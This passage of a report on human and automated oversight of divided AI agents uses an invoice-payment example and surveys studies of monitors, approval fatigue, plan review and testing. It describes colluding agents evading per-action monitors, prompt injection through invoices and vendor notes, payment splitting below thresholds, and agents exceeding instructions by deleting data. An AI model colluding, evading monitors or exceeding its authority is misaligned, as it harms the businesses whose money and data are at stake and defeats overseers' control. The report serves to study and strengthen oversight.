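| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian were very effective against one compromised agent, but no defence measurably reduced collusion. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The guardian's result suggests that a history isn't enough if the guardian still judges one action at a time. None of the four defences reviewed the finished code as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a review would work.

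The attacks used fixed templates and did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed against the monitor more often than the 12% in the table. The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. Agents usually recovered by trying again, with no measurable loss in completed work. Raising the alarm threshold removed the false blocks, but the compromised agent then succeeded 30% of the time.

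Collusion isn't always worth defending against. When Hagag and colleagues had agents divide up software tasks, the colluding agents gained no measurable advantage even without a defence. Dividing the work created a different risk in a test of browser agents, where the model Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of harmful requests working alone and 36% when a coordinator directed specialists.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the controls Anthropic used when 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and all its requests to the shared code and database passed through one gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions. A gateway like this gives an auditor one place to record what agents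 exchange. The monitor still has to connect actions by different agents, which the defences in ORBIT seem to have failed to do.

### The access that an overseer needs

A monitor for all of version two, like a complete log, would bring together the mail, ledger entries and payments that the developer had kept apart, so it would be a valuable target. If the monitor is a language model, it would also read any instructions an attacker had put in an invoice. It couldn't make a payment without permission to do so, but those instructions might cause it to ignore a theft or, if it could stop payments, to block legitimate ones.

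Sterling's meta-agent has even more authority, because every change to the shared state depends on it. To make this safer, Sterling gives it a fixed list of checks that ordinary code can carry out, and leaves the difficult judgements to the other agents. The design does not cover the confidentiality of the log, which stores a copy of the new global state after each approved change.

An overseer doesn't always need the full records. A component can enforce the $100,000 limit exactly using only the amount already spent and the amount of the next purchase, without seeing the seller's name or the reason for buying. For the inactive suppliers, each component could send the monitor a supplier number, the type of action and the time. The monitor could then detect a search, a change of bank details and a payment for the same supplier without reading any mail.

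But that monitor would miss a fraud whose only sign was an odd sentence in an email. Leaving a field out of the monitor's view can reduce but never increase the statistical distance between honest and dishonest behaviour. The developer must therefore decide which kinds of joint misconduct to look for before knowing which will occur, and each additional field makes the monitor a more valuable target.

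## How much a human overseer can take in

A monitor that combines evidence from several components still has to send its alerts to a person, and many companies also want a person to approve important actions in advance. Splitting an agent creates more places to ask for approval and more records to read. The extra detail helps overseers only if they have time to read it and a reason to keep paying attention.

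### The clerk's working day

Some of the extra work of splitting an agent comes at the start. In version one of the invoice assistant, the developer makes four access decisions, one for each power. Version two has five components, so the developer has to allow or refuse 20 combinations of component and power. Most are easy to refuse, but somebody has to check them again whenever the system changes.

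The log also grows. If version one makes four tool calls per invoice, 200 invoices a day produce 800 log entries. Version two makes the same calls, but each of its four specialised components also receives a task and sends a reply for every invoice, which adds 1,600 messages a day to the log.

Approvals usually cost the most because they recur with every invoice. Suppose a clerk has to approve the Reader's record, the Matcher's result and the payment, and takes 20 seconds over each. The daily total is

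$$200 \times 3 \times 20\ \text{s} = 12{,}000\ \text{s} = 3\ \text{h}\ 20\ \text{min}.$$

The split creates three obvious places to put approvals, but the company doesn't have to use all three. It could save time in several ways, and each would change what the clerk can catch. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Procedure | Time per day | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals per invoice, 20 seconds each | 3 h 20 min | The clerk sees every step, but only one at a time |
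| One approval per invoice, 30 seconds each | 1 h 40 min | The clerk can compare the record, order and payment |
| Lists of 20 invoices, three minutes each | 30 min | Duplicates on a list appear together, but one click releases 20 payments |
| Three approvals, only for the one invoice in five above 1,000 euros | 40 min | Nobody checks the smaller invoices |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewing actions in a finished batch so that people can judge related ones together. For example, a list could reveal a double payment when each payment looks harmless to a clerk who approves one invoice at a time.

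A threshold saves time but gives an attacker a reason to stay below it. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. The company should therefore apply its threshold to the total it pays a supplier over a set period, such as a month.

### How people respond to frequent requests

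These calculations assume that the clerk reads each request. Research on phone permissions gives reason to doubt this. Android used to show people the permissions an app wanted when they installed it, so that they could cancel if the list looked excessive. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used this information. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they looked at permissions. In a laboratory experiment, 17% looked during installation and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), a co-author. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that few users understood the permissions either.

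Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. People may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

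If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

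At 20 seconds per approval, the invoice clerk would reach the fiftieth request in 17 minutes, with 550 left. The clerk might do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own code or their employer's money. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts. But the test measured whether people refused a bad request, which is much more informative than how often they click "allow".

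Many people avoid the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` did not show what the script would do.

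Some developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a language-model classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, though the later test suggests that few people do. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

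*Options, Not Clicks* keeps "Always Allow" but limits each grant to a stated boundary. For the Payer, that could mean a standing approval to pay one supplier up to a monthly total. This is closer to least authority than a general right to pay, and removes most repeated requests.

Splitting an agent also makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. A component receives its coordinator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a classifier that checks only that component may treat all of the component's actions as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the coordinator delegates a task and again when the result comes back.

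### From a readable record to a better decision

Good provenance records let a clerk trace where a payment came from, but researchers have to measure people's decisions to learn whether the records reduce mistakes. Anthropic's test did this for single prompts, and several studies have done it for fuller records, plans and live supervision. None of them compared a divided agent with an undivided one.

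A scenario from Hossain and colleagues comes closest to the invoice example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

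Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
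| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More evidence clearly went with better decisions, but it is less certain that organising the evidence helped further. After adjustment, the last display reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with either display, and a divided agent could produce many such chains.

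At these median times, the clerk would need about 2 hours 43 minutes to answer 600 short prompts, but 1 hour 51 minutes to answer 200 well-organised ones that each cover a whole invoice. The company may therefore save the clerk time by asking for one informed decision per invoice instead of three uninformed ones. Over time, the clerk would probably do worse than these volunteers, because far fewer than half of real requests are fraudulent.

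*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent's usual trace of steps, summaries and screenshots. On a task to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the participants and agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts.

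For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. When people using the display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A divided agent could encourage the same mistake, because a sequence of reading, matching and paying looks reasonable even when the amount is wrong.

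### Approving the plan once

Developers already combine several kinds of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Planning with the agent is attractive because one decision can replace many. People also seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, not because of an error in the plan.

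*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing an agent's plans improves results. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo attempted six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, and three of its six plans had faults. The study split 248 participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each step. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

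| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person checks each step |
|---|---|---|
| Person cannot edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Involving people did not improve results consistently. In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step and then carried out only one, and editing the plan raised success from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But for setting an alarm, where the original plan was correct, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then worked alone. Checking each step helped most with a trip to Japan, because the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Taking part also increased people's mental workload.

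People were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a faulty one, and people averaged about 50% correct in every condition. Someone who trusted all six original plans would get the same score. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty one. The agent used an old model, so a current one would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to notice.

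*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a clerk might approve "pay the matching invoice" before the Reader reports 1,480 euros as 1,840. Approving a plan written as a program has the same limitation.

### Watching the agent work

A person who watches the agent can see those details and stop it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They supervised the agent by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with it.

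Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16, but their results show higher avoidance in ten, no difference in four and lower avoidance in two. Each rate for a single design is based on only about ten people, so those rates are uncertain.

Much of the success came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervised runs also did worst on those five.

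| Manipulation | Person alone avoided it | Person supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervision still helped with four of these five. People often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a manipulation without recognising it. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. Five components with separate displays could divide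 a supervisor's attention further.

Experienced Claude Code users appear to prefer watching the agent to approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users. This may be a sensible use of their attention, although the data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents, in which the method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

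### Reviewing by exception

The company could also let routine invoices through and show the clerk only unusual ones. If software selects ten of the 200 invoices, the clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes. The chance of catching a bad invoice is then

$$P(\text{caught}) = q \times h,$$

where *q* is the chance that the software selects it and *h* the chance that the clerk recognises the problem once it is selected. With *q* at 80% and *h* at 90%, the company catches 72% of bad invoices. Better displays can raise *h*, but no amount of care by the clerk can make up for a low *q*.

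*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models make this kind of selection in software work. One of its three sets contains 100 real conversations in which a user objected to a decision the agent had made on its own, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model acting as monitor reads everything before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should check, along with the evidence for it.

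The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of conversations. A method that groups related evidence and shows how it connects raised this range to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average without this method fell from 67% on the shortest third of conversations to 42% on the longest third. Smaller components might therefore help a monitor by giving it shorter histories, but only if the decision and its evidence stay in the same history.

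AgentMonBench measures what a monitor could show a person, but not how the person would use it. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which their method led a coding agent to report problems it had otherwise left out, including test data that had leaked into training. These cases show how such reports could be useful, but the researchers did not run a controlled comparison of users' decisions.

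### Supervising through tests

When a system produces too much work for anyone to read, people can write tests and review the results. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on this in early 2026 when 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. They worked in separate containers without a coordinator or asking for permission, and shared their code through a common store.

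Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding tools. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because all 16 kept hitting the same fault and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini had the test program compile most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled. This let agents work on different faults at once. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to test combinations.

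The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. But the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some computers, because the code it produced for that stage was too large. Passing tests of correct behaviour did not guarantee speed, completeness or well-written code. Carlini says it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, and that he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally checked.

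A second part of AgentMonBench shows how a fault can get past tests. Sun and colleagues changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs and confirmed that each program still passed its existing tests after any one of the changes. In one example, a program meant to accept only exact answers began to accept answers with a similar meaning. Models that compared the code with its documentation found some of these changes, but the best scored only 0.73 out of 1 for explaining what had changed.

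The invoice company could hold each day's payments until evening and test them together before releasing them. Ordinary code could confirm that every payment has an approved order, that no invoice number appears twice and that no supplier's account changed that week. The clerk would then review only the payments that failed. These tests would stop the double payment, whichever component was responsible, but they would miss a bill that a supplier sent again under a new number unless somebody had added a test for that too.
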